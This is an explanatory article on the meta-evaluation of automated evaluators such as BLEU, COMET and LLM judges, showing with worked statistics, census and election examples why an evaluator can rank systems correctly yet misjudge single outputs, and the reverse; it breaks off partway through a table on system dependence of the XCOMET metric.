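# Why a metric can rank AI systems correctly yet misjudge individual outputs, and the reverse

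## What automated evaluators are and the decisions they serve

An automated evaluator is a program that scores or labels the output of an AI system in place of a person. Developers use them because human judgment is slow and expensive. Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2008) reported in *Further Meta-Evaluation of Machine Translation* that one year's comparison of about 30 translation systems took more than 100 people and 266 hours of labour. A program can score the same translations in minutes, and developers can rerun it whenever they change a system. Companies now use such scores to choose between models, train them, decide whether to release them, and block individual outputs before they reach users.

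Ranking systems and judging individual outputs require different kinds of accuracy. An evaluator can rank two systems correctly while misjudging a large share of their outputs, or judge most outputs correctly and still rank the systems in the wrong order.

Here, a system is a model or pipeline, and an output is its response to one prompt. Some researchers call an output an instance, and machine translation researchers usually call it a segment. A reference label is the judgment that counts as correct, usually an expert's rating or an answer that a program can check. Meta-evaluation tests evaluators against reference labels.

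### Four kinds of evaluator

Translation metrics have a long record of systematic testing. In 2002 Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, proposed to score a machine translation by its overlap with human translations of the same text. Their program counts what fraction of the candidate's words occur in the human versions, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. A word cannot match more often than it occurs in a single human version, so a candidate that only repeats "the" scores badly. For one Chinese sentence, a fluent candidate matched on 17 of its 18 words and 10 of its 17 word pairs. A garbled one, about troops "forever hearing the activity guidebook", matched on 8 of 14 words and 1 of 13 pairs. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the four fractions, p₁ to p₄, and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

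BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BLEU's brevity penalty (BP) is 1 when the candidate text is longer than the human one. Otherwise it is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the human text and c is the length of the candidate. Many later metrics use neural networks instead of counting words. COMET-22, a common one, is a network trained on human ratings of earlier translations.

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to evaluate answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to do this. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and two answers, and names the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it gives one answer a score. In reference-guided grading, the prompt also contains a correct solution. One example in the paper asks how a central bank's bond purchases affect daily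 life. One assistant repeats phrases about the money supply, and another explains interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, as judge, picks the second and gives reasons. Pairwise verdicts can depend on the order of the answers. When the researchers swapped the order of two deliberately similar answers, GPT-4 returned the same verdict in only 65% of cases.

A reward model is usually a language model too, but it returns a number instead of text. Its developers train it on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked the better one. They then use its scores to train a further model or to choose among that model's outputs.

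A safety classifier assigns a label, such as harmful or harmless, to a prompt, an output or both. Many first compute a probability, and the operator sets the threshold above which an output counts as harmful. A lower threshold catches more harmful outputs but also stops more harmless ones.

One language model can fill several of these roles. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) describes LLM judges used to measure performance, to supply rewards or feedback during training, and to produce data, for instance by annotating text.

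### From single scores to a system's score

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the scoring of single outputs with the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano". A system translates it as "I don't speak Spanish!", which scores 25 out of 100. Suppose this is system A, and system B's translation, "We don't speak Italian", scores 90. Suppose also that both systems translate three more sentences and an expert rates all eight translations on the same scale. The other figures in this table are invented.

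| | A, evaluator | A, expert | B, evaluator | B, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 25 | 20 | 90 | 100 |
| Prompt 2 | 80 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Prompt 3 | 75 | 70 | 85 | 40 |
| Prompt 4 | 60 | 40 | 75 | 50 |
| Average | 60 | 45 | 80 | 70 |

The bottom row holds the system scores, which are usually averages. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) also tries the median and the share of comparisons that a system wins, while BLEU adds up its word counts over the whole test set before dividing.

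Whether this evaluator is "accurate" depends on which of three questions one has in mind.

The evaluator ranks the systems in the right order, since B has the higher average score from both the evaluator and the expert. System-level validity is how well these two orders match, usually over many more than two systems.

The evaluator's average score is 15 points too high for system A and 10 points too high for system B. Each gap is the evaluator's bias toward that system. The evaluator still ranks the two systems correctly, but only because the gaps are nearly equal. The accuracy of the average matters when someone compares it with a fixed threshold. For example, a company that releases any system with an average of at least 75 would release B based on the evaluator's average but not based on the expert's.

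Instance-level validity is whether the evaluator's verdict on a particular output is right, and here it is poor. On prompt 2, the evaluator scores A's translation higher, while the expert scores B's higher. On prompt 3, their preferences are reversed. The evaluator picks the better translation on two of the four prompts, no more than expected by chance. It also gives 85 to a translation that the expert scores at 40, and a reader who relied on that one score could not detect the error.

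### The basic statistics

Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. The common version, Pearson's coefficient, is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one, and 0 when there is no linear relation. Over the eight translations above it is 0.62. A high correlation doesn't show that the averages are right, because an evaluator that gave every output 15 points too many would still have a correlation of 1. A few extreme cases can also account for much of a correlation. Without the one gross mistranslation, "I don't speak Spanish!", the figure for the remaining seven falls to 0.33.

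Kendall's tau measures how closely two orderings agree. It is the number of pairs of items that both orderings arrange the same way, minus the number they arrange in opposite ways, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, if people rank four systems P, Q, R, S from best to worst and an evaluator's average scores rank them P, R, Q, S, the orderings agree on five of the six pairs and differ on Q and R, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. If the evaluator had put the worst system first, giving S, P, Q, R, three pairs would be wrong and tau would be 0, even though P, Q and R would still be in the right order relative to each other. Spearman's rho, a related measure, is the correlation between the two sets of ranks. It is 0.8 for P, R, Q, S and −0.2 for S, P, Q, R.

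The agreement rate is the share of verdicts on which the evaluator matches the reference label. It means little unless we also know how much agreement to expect by chance and how often people agree with one another. Callison-Burch and colleagues found that two annotators comparing the same pair of translations gave the same answer (better, worse or equal) 58% of the time, against their estimate of 33% by chance. More recent human scores are also noisy. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's Hunyuan team had ten annotators score 651 translations from 0 to 100, and the ten scores for one translation had an average standard deviation of almost 16 points. The team's LLM judge was more consistent, varying by about 3 points across ten runs, but it picked the better of two translations, by a standard that experts had revised, only 60% of the time, against an average of 55% for the annotators.

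Judging yes-or-no labels requires two further rates. Suppose experts find 40 harmful outputs among 200, and a safety classifier flags 30 of these and 8 of the 160 harmless ones. Its true positive rate, the share of harmful outputs that it flags, is 30/40, or 75%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless outputs that it flags, is 8/160, or 5%. The classifier's labels match the experts' on 182 of the 200 outputs, or 91%. But a program that flagged nothing would match them on 160, or 80%, while missing every harmful output.

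### Which decision needs which answer

| Decision | What the evaluator has to get right |
|---|---|
| Pick a model | Is the order of the systems right? |
| Pick one of several answers to a prompt | Is the answer with the highest score really the best of them, or close to it? |
| Train a model on the scores | Does a higher score mean a better output to the same prompt, also for the new kinds of output that training brings about? |
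| Release a system | Is the system's average, such as its share of harmful outputs, on the correct side of a fixed limit? |
| Block an output | Is the verdict on this output right, and how many harmless outputs does the evaluator stop? |

The hypothetical evaluator above would be good enough for choosing a model but useless for choosing an answer. A release decision sometimes rests on a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In that setting, an evaluator's average score being 10 points too high can matter more than any error in how it ranks systems.

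WMT26 (2026), the conference where translation researchers compare their evaluators, added a task in which a program must say whether a translation is free of errors, so that a publisher can use it without human review. A translation counts as error-free if its human score is at least 85 and the annotators marked no error in it. The organisers expected one label to be more common than the other, in which case a program that labels every translation as faulty could score well on simple agreement. They therefore included such a program as a baseline and scored programs with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which takes all four combinations of label and verdict into account.

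### How translation research came to report two levels

Papineni and colleagues tested BLEU on three commercial translation programs and two human translators. Across these five, its scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the ratings of people who judged the English alone and 0.96 with those of bilingual raters. A footnote warns that scores on individual sentences will often differ from human judgment. For example, a translation that uses the fluent phrase "East Asian economy" loses heavily if every human version has "economy of East Asia". Papineni and colleagues expected such errors to cancel out when systems are compared, because the metric treats all systems alike and the human versions differ in style. Whether the errors cancel depends on the systems as well as the metric, and three programs and two people were a weak test of that.

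Developers soon needed to know which sentences their system got wrong, as well as how it ranked. Kulesza and Shieber (2004) argued in *A Learning Approach to Improving Sentence-Level MT Evaluation* that a metric that works only over long texts is of little use for finding such errors. On 633 single sentences, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 0.25. The correlation between two human judges was only 0.46, so part of BLEU's low score was due to disagreement in the ratings.

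In 2008 the yearly translation workshop began to report how well metrics agreed with people on both whole systems and single sentences. Callison-Burch and colleagues used Spearman's rho for systems. For sentences, they counted how often a metric gave the higher score to the translation that a person had ranked higher. A version of the metric METEOR reached a rho of 0.81 for translation into English, the best result against the human ranking of sentences, and matched people on 51% of pairs of translations. Random scores would have matched people on about 50%, because the organisers counted pairs and left out those that people had called ties. The organisers had argued that chance was below one half because the metric had to order a whole list.

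System-level and text-level comparisons also differ in how many data points they have. In *Human vs Automatic Metrics*, Shimorina (2018) compared nine programs that turn structured data into text. Only one correlation between a metric and a human rating was statistically significant across the nine systems, whereas all of them were significant across individual texts, with strengths from 0.49 to 0.73. A weak correlation across many texts can reach significance more easily than a strong one across nine systems.

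The best metric for ranking systems may not be the best for scoring individual segments. In the 2025 results of Lavie and colleagues, GPT-4.1 as a judge tied for first at ranking systems but came eighteenth on single segments. YiSi-1, an older metric that compares a translation with a human one by similarity of meaning, was fourth on systems and first on segments. The organisers had picked unusually hard and long texts and could not fully explain the result. In the 2026 results that *Hy-MT3* reprints, the strongest LLM judges lead at both levels, but some lower-ranked metrics still change order between levels. COMET-22 beats spBLEU, a variant of BLEU, on segments (0.610 to 0.566) but loses to it on systems (0.862 to 0.885). The two years used different segment-level measures and a different mix of languages, so comparing them does not show how much of the change came from better judges.

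LLM judges came into wide use without this double test. Zheng and colleagues supported the practice by reporting that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. That rate measures agreement on individual comparisons. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, other early studies correlated a judge's scores with the human scores in existing benchmarks. Gera and colleagues point out that people who want to rank models tend to choose a judge based on such results. However, the number of errors a judge makes doesn't show whether those errors are spread evenly across the systems it compares.

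## How an evaluator can rank systems correctly and misjudge many outputs

An evaluator can make a great many errors and still rank systems correctly, provided the errors fall evenly on all of them. Suppose that 80% of system A's outputs are good and 70% of system B's. An evaluator labels every output good or bad, and it is right 70% of the time, whether the output is good or bad and whichever system wrote it. It therefore labels as good 70% of the good outputs and 30% of the bad ones:

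System A: 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.62

System B: 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.58

The evaluator correctly ranks system A above system B, although 30% of its verdicts are wrong. Its average scores are poor estimates, 18 points too low for A and 12 points too low for B. Individual labels can be even less reliable. Out of 1,000 outputs from system A, the evaluator labels 380 as bad, and 240 of those are good.

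More generally, if the evaluator errs at the same rate e on good and bad outputs, a system whose true share of good outputs is p gets an average score of e + (1 − 2e)p. The errors shrink the gap between any two systems by the factor 1 − 2e, here 0.4, so a true gap of 10 points becomes 4. As long as e is below one half, the better system still scores higher.

### The price in sample size

A smaller gap is harder to tell from chance. The standard error of a difference measures how far it typically strays because the test covers only a sample of outputs. For two shares q₁ and q₂, each measured on n separate outputs, it is

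√{[q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂)] / n}

A common rule of thumb is to require a gap of at least two standard errors. Solving for n gives 4 × [q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂)] / gap². With true labels, n is 4 × 0.37 / 0.10², or about 150 outputs per system. With the evaluator's labels, it is 4 × 0.479 / 0.04², or about 1,200. The same formula gives the other rows of this table.

| Evaluator's accuracy | A's average | B's average | Gap | Outputs needed per system |
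|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 150 |
| 90% | 74% | 66% | 8 points | 260 |
| 70% | 62% | 58% | 4 points | 1,200 |
| 60% | 56% | 54% | 2 points | 4,950 |
| 55% | 53% | 52% | 1 point | 19,950 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | none | no number is enough |

At these sizes, the better system comes out ahead about 98% of the time. With only 150 outputs per system, the 70% evaluator would get the order right about 76% of the time. If both systems answer the same prompts, somewhat fewer outputs are usually needed, because a hard prompt lowers both averages. Labelling eight times as many outputs is a lot of extra work for people but not for a program.

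Scores on a scale behave the same way. The *Hy-MT3* annotators' errors were almost 16 points. Independent errors of that size would shift the average over 1,000 translations by only about 16/√1000, or half a point.

If the errors on any two outputs have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error over n outputs is (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ], where σ is the standard deviation of a single error. As n grows, this approaches ρσ², whereas it would approach zero if the errors were independent. With σ at 16 points and ρ at 0.01, the average error has a standard deviation of at least 1.6 points, however many outputs the evaluator scores. Errors are correlated when, for example, an evaluator scores every output with a bulleted list too low. If all systems use lists equally often, that error cancels out when they are compared.

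### Why a metric can beat a few human ratings

Human ratings are also only a sample, usually a small one. In *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, Wei and Jia (2021) compared human ratings and metrics by how often each ranks the worse of two systems higher. They treated human ratings as unbiased but highly variable, and metrics as biased but nearly constant from one test set to the next.

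A made-up case shows how bias and noise can trade off. System A is truly 2 points better than system B on a 100-point scale, and single human ratings have a standard deviation of 27 points. With 100 ratings per system, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 27 × √(2/100), or 3.8 points, so the human ratings put B first about 30% of the time. A metric scores enough outputs to cut that standard error to 0.3 points, but its bias raises B's score by 1 point relative to A's. A still leads by 1 point on average, which is more than three standard errors, so the metric almost never gets the order wrong. If the bias were 3 points, the metric would put B first almost every time, and scoring more outputs would make the wrong order look more certain.

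To measure this on real systems, Wei and Jia took 1,324 pairs of translation systems from four years of the annual translation workshop. They resampled the data 10,000 times and split each metric's disagreement with the human ranking into three parts. The first, which they call bias, is the share of pairs the metric would get wrong even with unlimited outputs. The other two are chance variation in the metric's scores and noise in the human ranking.

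| Metric | Pairs on which it disagreed with people | Part due to bias |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore (translation) | 10.2% | 8.6 points |
| BLEU (translation) | 14.1% | 12.7 points |
| ROUGE (summaries) | 29.6% | 29.4 points |

BERTScore compares a translation with a human-written one using a language model's representations of the words, and ROUGE counts the word sequences that a summary shares with human-written ones. The summaries came from a smaller collection of 17 systems with 100 outputs each. In all three rows, almost all the error is bias, which favours some systems over others and remains however many outputs are averaged. Averaging had already removed most of the random error, so longer test sets would have improved these metrics by only a point or two.

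BERTScore ranked pairs of translation systems as accurately as about 600 human ratings per system would have. Wei and Jia also simulated a perfect annotator, whose score for each translation equals the average of many human ratings. BERTScore did as well as about 300 judgments from this annotator. Even perfect scores for single outputs leave some error in a system's average, because some samples happen to contain more of its good translations than others. Reliably detecting a 1-point difference would take at least 10,000 perfect judgments, and the top five Chinese-to-English systems of 2019 were less than 3 points apart.

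The comparison depends on whose ratings count as correct. Wei and Jia defined the correct score as the average opinion of the workshop's raters, a mix of crowdworkers and researchers. Professional linguists notice errors that crowdworkers miss and sometimes rank systems differently. If the linguists' ratings were the standard, the crowdworkers' ratings would also be biased, and collecting more of them would not remove the bias.

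### Robinson's census correlations

Social scientists had already seen in census data that patterns in averages can differ from patterns among individuals. Robinson's 1950 paper *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* used the 1930 United States census to compare correlations across people with correlations across places, which he called "ecological" correlations. His data covered 97 million people aged ten and over.

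| Correlation of illiteracy with | Individuals | 48 states | Nine regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being born abroad | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

In the first row, the averages greatly exaggerate a real association: about 16% of Black Americans were illiterate, against 3% of white Americans. In the second row they reverse it. About 10% of people born abroad were illiterate, against 3% of those born in the country, yet states with more immigrants had less illiteracy, because immigrants tended to settle where the native-born population was more literate. (Robinson's state figures for this row contained a mistake. The corrected correlation is −0.46, still with the opposite sign.)

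Robinson explained why the correlations need not match. One can calculate the correlation between states from each state's totals alone, such as how many residents were immigrants and how many were illiterate. The correlation between individuals also depends on how many immigrants were illiterate, and many different numbers fit the same totals. Researchers later used the term "ecological fallacy" for the error of inferring a relationship between individuals from group averages.

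For evaluators, systems take the place of states and outputs take the place of people. A table of each system's average scores from the evaluator and from the experts doesn't show whether both gave high scores to the same outputs.

### Splitting the covariance

The link between the two levels is an identity. Let x be the evaluator's score for an output and y the expert's score, with x̄ and ȳ their averages over all outputs, and x̄ₛ and ȳₛ their averages for system s. Each score's distance from the overall average has two parts:

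x − x̄ = (x − x̄ₛ) + (x̄ₛ − x̄)

Do the same for y, multiply the two expressions and add up the products over all outputs. The mixed terms vanish, because the distances from a system's own average add up to zero within that system. This leaves

Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) = Σ nₛ(x̄ₛ − x̄)(ȳₛ − ȳ) + Σ(x − x̄ₛ)(y − ȳₛ)

where nₛ is the number of outputs from system s, and the middle sum runs over systems. Divided by the number of outputs, the left side is the total covariance, a measure of how x and y vary together. On the right are the covariance between systems and the covariance within systems. System-level validity depends on the between-system part alone.

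*Bats, bugs, and babies* (Marx-Stoelting, Tralau and colleagues, 2025), a critique of a study of pesticides and infant deaths, uses 16 invented data points in four groups to illustrate the ecological fallacy. Here each group stands for a system, and each point gives the evaluator's score followed by the expert's. Read this way, the data show how much an evaluator's agreement with experts about systems can differ from its agreement with them about individual outputs.

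| System | Four outputs (evaluator, expert) | Evaluator's average | Expert's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 3) (1, 0) (0, 2) (2, 0) | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 2 | (1, 4) (2, 1) (1, 3) (3, 0) | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| 3 | (2, 5) (3, 2) (2, 4) (4, 1) | 2.75 | 3.00 |
| 4 | (3, 6) (4, 3) (3, 5) (5, 1) | 3.75 | 3.75 |

The evaluator ranks the four systems perfectly, and its average scores for them have a correlation of 0.998 with the expert's. Across the 16 individual outputs, the correlation is −0.07, because the sum of cross-products is +17 between systems and −20 within them, which leaves −3. After subtracting each system's averages, the correlation is −0.94. In every system, the output with the evaluator's highest score has the expert's lowest score or ties for it. Someone who used this evaluator to choose a system and then one of its outputs would therefore end up with the best system's worst output.

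In terms of correlations, the identity becomes

r = ηₓηᵧ × r_between + √(1 − ηₓ²) × √(1 − ηᵧ²) × r_within

In this equation, which Robinson gave in rearranged form, ηₓ² is the share of the variance in the evaluator's scores that lies between systems, and ηᵧ² is the same share for the expert's scores. The correlation over all outputs therefore depends on how different the systems are. It would fall to −0.59 if the averages in the table were half as far apart, and rise to 0.73 if they were three times as far apart. In both cases, the correlation of the averages would still be 0.998 and the correlation within systems would still be −0.94. A high correlation over outputs pooled from very unequal systems is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator can judge the outputs of any one system.

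An evaluator's average scores for systems can correlate almost perfectly with an expert's even when the evaluator cannot tell which of a system's outputs are better. Suppose the systems' true averages have a standard deviation of 5 points. The evaluator's and the expert's scores for single outputs both scatter around the system's true average with a standard deviation of 20 points, independently of each other. Across single outputs from all the systems, the correlation between their scores is 25/(25 + 400), or 0.06. Averaging 1,000 outputs per system divides the variance of the scatter, 400, by 1,000, so the correlation between the averages is 25/(25 + 0.4), or 0.98.

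### Simpson's paradox

Simpson's paradox also involves groups and reversals, but it can arise when every label is known and correct. One system can do better than another on every type of prompt and worse overall, if the two answer different mixtures of prompts.

| | Good outputs, easy prompts | Good outputs, hard prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| System C | 720 of 900 (80%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 75% |
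| System D | 90 of 100 (90%) | 360 of 900 (40%) | 45% |

System D is better on both easy and hard prompts, but most of its prompts were hard. Giving both systems the same prompts removes the reversal, because both overall averages then reflect the same mix of easy and hard prompts.

Simpson's paradox occurs when the relationship within groups conflicts with the relationship in the pooled data. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a relationship between group averages also holds between individuals. Giving every system the same prompts does not prevent this mistake, because the 16 outputs above could all be answers to the same four prompts.

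### When averages do reveal something about individuals

Robinson advised against substituting correlations between places for correlations between people. According to King's *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* (1997), Robinson's article drove many researchers away from aggregate data and led others to look for ways to use it. They have developed two main tools, bounds and regression, and both apply to evaluators.

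The two averages alone limit how often the evaluator and the experts can agree, with no further assumptions. In the first example, experts call 80% of system A's outputs good and the evaluator passes 62%. They agree most often if experts call good every output that the evaluator passes. They then agree on 62% of outputs as good and 20% as bad, or 82% in all. They agree least often if the evaluator passes all the bad outputs, in which case they agree on only 42%. The actual agreement rate is 70%.

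The bounds on agreement are tight when almost all outputs have the same label, but the evaluator may still mislabel all the others. If experts call 99% of outputs good and the evaluator calls 98% good, they agree on at least 97% of outputs, even if the evaluator passes every output the experts call bad.

Mild assumptions can narrow the range. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) does this by assuming the sign of certain associations. In our example, assuming that the evaluator passes good outputs at least as often as bad ones raises the lower bound from 42% to 57%.

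Regression gives a single answer but requires a stronger assumption. In 1953 the statistician Leo Goodman described how to draw a line through the averages of many groups and extend it to imaginary groups with only one kind of member. For systems A and B, the line runs through the points (70%, 58%) and (80%, 62%), where the first number is the true share of good outputs and the second is the evaluator's average. The line gives an average of 30% for a system with no good outputs and 70% for a system with only good outputs. These are exactly the rates at which the evaluator passes bad and good outputs, and calculating them this way requires only the averages.

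The calculation works because the evaluator has the same error rates on both systems. Suppose instead that it passes 75% of A's good outputs and 10% of A's bad ones, while its rates for B stay at 70% and 30%. A's average is still 62% (0.75 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20), so the line stays the same, but the rates it gives for A are now wrong.

Trends across groups can badly mislead us about individuals, as election data show. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) plots the 1968 vote for George Wallace, a segregationist candidate for president. In North Carolina, counties with more Black residents gave Wallace more votes, so a regression line would suggest that Black voters supported him more than others did. But in a survey covering the former Confederate states, only 0.3% of Black respondents who had voted reported voting for Wallace. The line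 is misleading because white voters supported him more strongly in counties with more Black residents.

King's model combines the two tools. It lets each group's voting rate vary from precinct to precinct, assumes the rates follow a bell-shaped distribution cut off at 0% and 100%, and keeps each precinct's estimates within its bounds. This rules out impossible results from older methods, such as an estimate that 115% of Black voters chose the Democrats. King acknowledged that no method would be accurate every time, because aggregation loses information about individuals.

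Critics objected that the model still needs the voting rates to be unrelated to a precinct's make-up. In *If the Assumption Fits*, Cho constructed six precincts in which 62% of minority voters and 43% of the majority supported Bill Clinton. Both groups supported him more in the Democratic-leaning precincts, which also had more minority voters. Goodman's regression gave 90% and 20%, and King's method gave 77% and 30%, closer but still far off. Cho also simulated 250 data sets with a strong link of this kind. On average, King's estimate for one group was 25 of its standard errors from the truth, so the method greatly understated its uncertainty. Separating Democratic from Republican precincts would solve the six-precinct example, but an analyst would have to know to divide them that way.

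*On "Solutions" to the Ecological Inference Problem* (Freedman, Klein and colleagues, 1998) tested King's method on data where the truth was known and found that its estimates were far off and its diagnostic checks unreliable. A much cruder model, which assumes that ethnicity makes no difference to voting within a precinct, did better. In *The Future of Ecological Inference Research* (1999), King replied that Freedman and his colleagues had misunderstood the method and refused to share their data and software. He later conceded that how well the method withstands false assumptions depends on the data, since the bounds are only sometimes informative.

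Kuriwaki and McCartan's later analysis supports the critics on the central point. It shows that King's basic model, like Goodman's regression, requires that a group's rate not depend, on average, on its share of the population or on the size of the area. This assumption can hold among areas that are alike in other respects, such as income or region, even when it fails overall, so controlling for those differences can help. But when Kuriwaki and McCartan tested old and new methods on elections with known answers, all of the methods tended to exaggerate how differently racial groups vote.

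For an evaluator, the equivalent assumption is that its error rates don't depend on how good a system is. This may not hold, because a stronger system may make subtler mistakes that an evaluator misses more often. But developers can check, because they can see the individual verdicts, unlike votes in a secret ballot. King noted in *Geography, Statistics, and Ecological Inference* that even a small survey of individuals makes the estimates much less dependent on assumptions. If experts labeled 100 randomly chosen outputs of system A, the estimate of the evaluator's agreement rate would usually be within about 9 points of the true 70%, whereas the averages alone leave a range of 40 points.

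## How an evaluator can judge most outputs correctly and rank systems wrongly

An evaluator that labels 95% of outputs correctly can still rank the worse of two systems first. Suppose it labels 1,000 outputs from each system, of which 900 of system A's and 860 of system B's are good. It labels 50 of A's good outputs as bad and 50 of B's bad outputs as good, and makes no other mistakes. It therefore counts 850 good outputs for A and 910 for B, and ranks B first.

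| | Truly good | Good but labelled bad | Bad but labelled good | Labelled good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 900 | 50 | 0 | 850 (85%) |
| System B | 860 | 0 | 50 | 910 (91%) |

The evaluator scores B 6 points above A, although A is really 4 points better. An evaluator that mislabelled 30% of each system's good outputs and 30% of its bad ones would make six times as many mistakes but still rank A first, by 66.0% to 64.4%.

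The evaluator can rank the systems wrongly even if its mistakes aren't all one-sided. If 35 of the 50 mistakes on A counted against it and 15 in its favour, and the reverse held for B, both systems would score 88%. B ranks above A once more than 70% of the mistakes on A count against it and more than 70% of those on B count in its favour.

### What an agreement rate guarantees

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give a formula for judge bias, their term for the evaluator's bias toward a system. The formula uses three numbers: b, the share of the system's outputs that are truly good; p, the share of good outputs that the evaluator labels good; and q, the share of bad outputs that it labels bad.

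Judge bias = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b

The first term is the share of all outputs that are bad but pass, and the second is the share that are good but fail. System A has q = 1 and p = 850/900, so its bias is −5 points. System B has p = 1 and q = 90/140, so its bias is +5 points.

The agreement rate depends on the same two terms, but adds them instead of subtracting one from the other:

Agreement = 1 − [(1 − q)(1 − b) + (1 − p)b]

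An evaluator's agreement rate doesn't show whether its two kinds of mistake, passing bad outputs and failing good ones, cancel out. If the agreement rate is r, the bias in a system's score can lie anywhere from −(1 − r) to +(1 − r). Both extremes are possible, by Proposition 2 in the paper, provided the system has enough bad outputs to pass wrongly or enough good ones to fail wrongly. In the worst case, the better system's score is too low by 1 − r and the other's is too high by 1 − r, so an agreement rate of r on both systems guarantees the right order only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r).

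| Agreement on each system | Gap needed to guarantee the right order |
|---|---|
| 80% | more than 40 points |
| 85% | more than 30 points |
| 95% | more than 10 points |
| 99% | more than 2 points |

The same bound applies to win rates in pairwise comparisons. Suppose an evaluator agrees with human preferences 80% of the time for each system, which is close to the rate that Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4. It is then guaranteed to rank two systems correctly only if their win rates differ by more than 40 points. Leading models often differ by a few points, so Dorner and colleagues conclude that agreement would have to exceed 99% for every model if it were the only basis for trusting the ranking. An agreement rate pooled over many systems gives an even weaker guarantee, because most of the mistakes may fall on two of them.

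This is a worst case, and real evaluators usually make mistakes in both directions. But a developer cannot tell from the agreement rate how far an evaluator is from the worst case.

### When the systems are better than the judge

Some LLM judges grade an answer by whether it matches the one they would give. If the systems are better than such a judge, it can mark correct answers wrong on the questions it would get wrong itself, and so rank a better system below a worse one.

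Proposition 1 in the same paper describes an extreme case with yes-or-no questions. Every model under evaluation is right wherever the judge is right, and on some further questions too. A model and the judge give the same answer when both are right or when both are wrong, since a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. Both are right as often as the judge is right. Both are wrong whenever the model is wrong, because the judge is then wrong as well. This gives

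Judged accuracy = judge's accuracy + (1 − model's true accuracy)

In this case, better models get lower scores. With a judge that is right on 80% of questions, a model with a true accuracy of 85% scores 95%, one with 95% scores 85%, and a flawless model scores 80%. Dorner and colleagues chose this case because earlier studies of real classifiers had found something close to it, with the better of two classifiers mostly right wherever the worse one is.

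The researchers illustrated the problem on MMLU, a test of four-option multiple-choice questions. In one example, they used the answers of GPT-4, which gets 84% of the questions right, as labels to rank Claude Sonnet and several fictitious models. They made the fictitious models by correcting some of Claude's wrong answers. Each correction lowers the judged score if GPT-4 made the same mistake as Claude, raises it if GPT-4 was right, and leaves it unchanged if GPT-4 made a different mistake. GPT-4's labels badly disturbed the order of these models. In a more realistic example, Llama 3 70B, with 79% accuracy, judged the ten best models on a public leaderboard. Its judgments changed their order a great deal, though they did not completely reverse it.

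A much less accurate judge ranked the models better. It gave the correct label 60% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise, but kept the models in almost perfect order. Its mistakes were unrelated to the models' mistakes, whereas real language models tend to make the same mistakes as one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on MMLU questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

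Kim and colleagues then used some of the models to judge the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it shared. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it rejected correct answers to questions it got wrong. This narrows the measured gap between weak and strong models, and can reverse their ranking when the judge shares many mistakes with the weaker model.

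Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge no better than the model it grades can at most halve the number of expert labels needed for an unbiased score. They make an exception for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. An evaluator that checks answers by running code, for instance, can recognise solutions that it could not have produced.

### One metric score, two human scores

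Uneven errors also affect metrics that score outputs on a scale. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak, 2024) examines XCOMET, a neural metric that had agreed best with human ratings in the 2023 comparison of translation metrics. The paper's main data are expert ratings of 1,177 segments from each of 15 Chinese-to-English systems. Each error the experts marked lowered the rating according to its severity, so the best possible rating was 0. Across segments, XCOMET's scores correlated with these ratings at 0.65, which is high for this task.

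An XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to an average human rating of −5.2 for Lan-BridgeMT, the system that experts ranked first, and −10.2 for NLLB-Greedy, which they ranked last. This is probably because XCOMET misses some errors that weaker systems make more often. Knowing which system produced a translation therefore gives evidence about its quality beyond its score. Averaging XCOMET scores ignores this difference between systems.

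To measure the effect, the researchers estimated what human rating to expect at each metric score. They fitted one curve to each system's data and one to the data from all systems together, allowing each curve only to rise or stay level as the metric score rises. They then used the pooled curve to convert a system's metric scores into predicted human ratings. The system's expected deviation (ED) is

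ED = average predicted human rating − average actual human rating

A positive ED means that the metric overrates the system. The SysDep score, short for system dependence, is the highest ED minus the lowest.

| System | Human average (rank) | XCOMET average (rank) | Predicted human average | ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lan-BridgeMT | −2.10 (1) | 0.889 (2) | −2.92 | −0.82 |
| GPT4-5shot | −2.31 (2) | 0.893 (1) | −2.80 | −0.49 |
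| ONLINE-A | −3.79 (6) | 0.856 (8) | −3.81 | −0.03 |
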